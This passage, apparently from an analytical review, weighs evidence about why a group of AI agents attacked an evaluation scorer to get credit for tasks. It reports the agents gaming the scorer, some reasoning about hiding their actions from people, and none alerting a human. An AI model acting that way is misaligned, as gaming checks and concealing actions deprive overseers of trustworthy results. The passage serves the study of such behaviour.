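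The events give the conclusion better support. The agents already had a general way to produce correct answers, and they believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, so stealing the same answers would have gained them little. This argument doesn't depend on how an analyst tagged anyone's reasoning, though it explains the group's overall direction better than any particular agent's choice. OpenAI describes the agents' goal as solving the evaluation tasks, which is compatible with this conclusion because fooling the scorer was a way to get credit for the tasks.

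The most reassuring findings about motives have the weakest support. In the sweeps, agents were only rarely found to reason about hiding their actions from people, and the clearest examples were fairly mild. A charitable analyst would produce this kind of result, and the investigators say they can't exclude stronger examples. They also report that no agent tried to alert a human, which is a somewhat safer claim because a warning that reached someone would probably have left a trace outside the transcripts.

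Researchers could have tested the main conclusion about motives by telling some agents that the scorer would accept any correct answer, however obtained, and checking whether those agents still joined the attack. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
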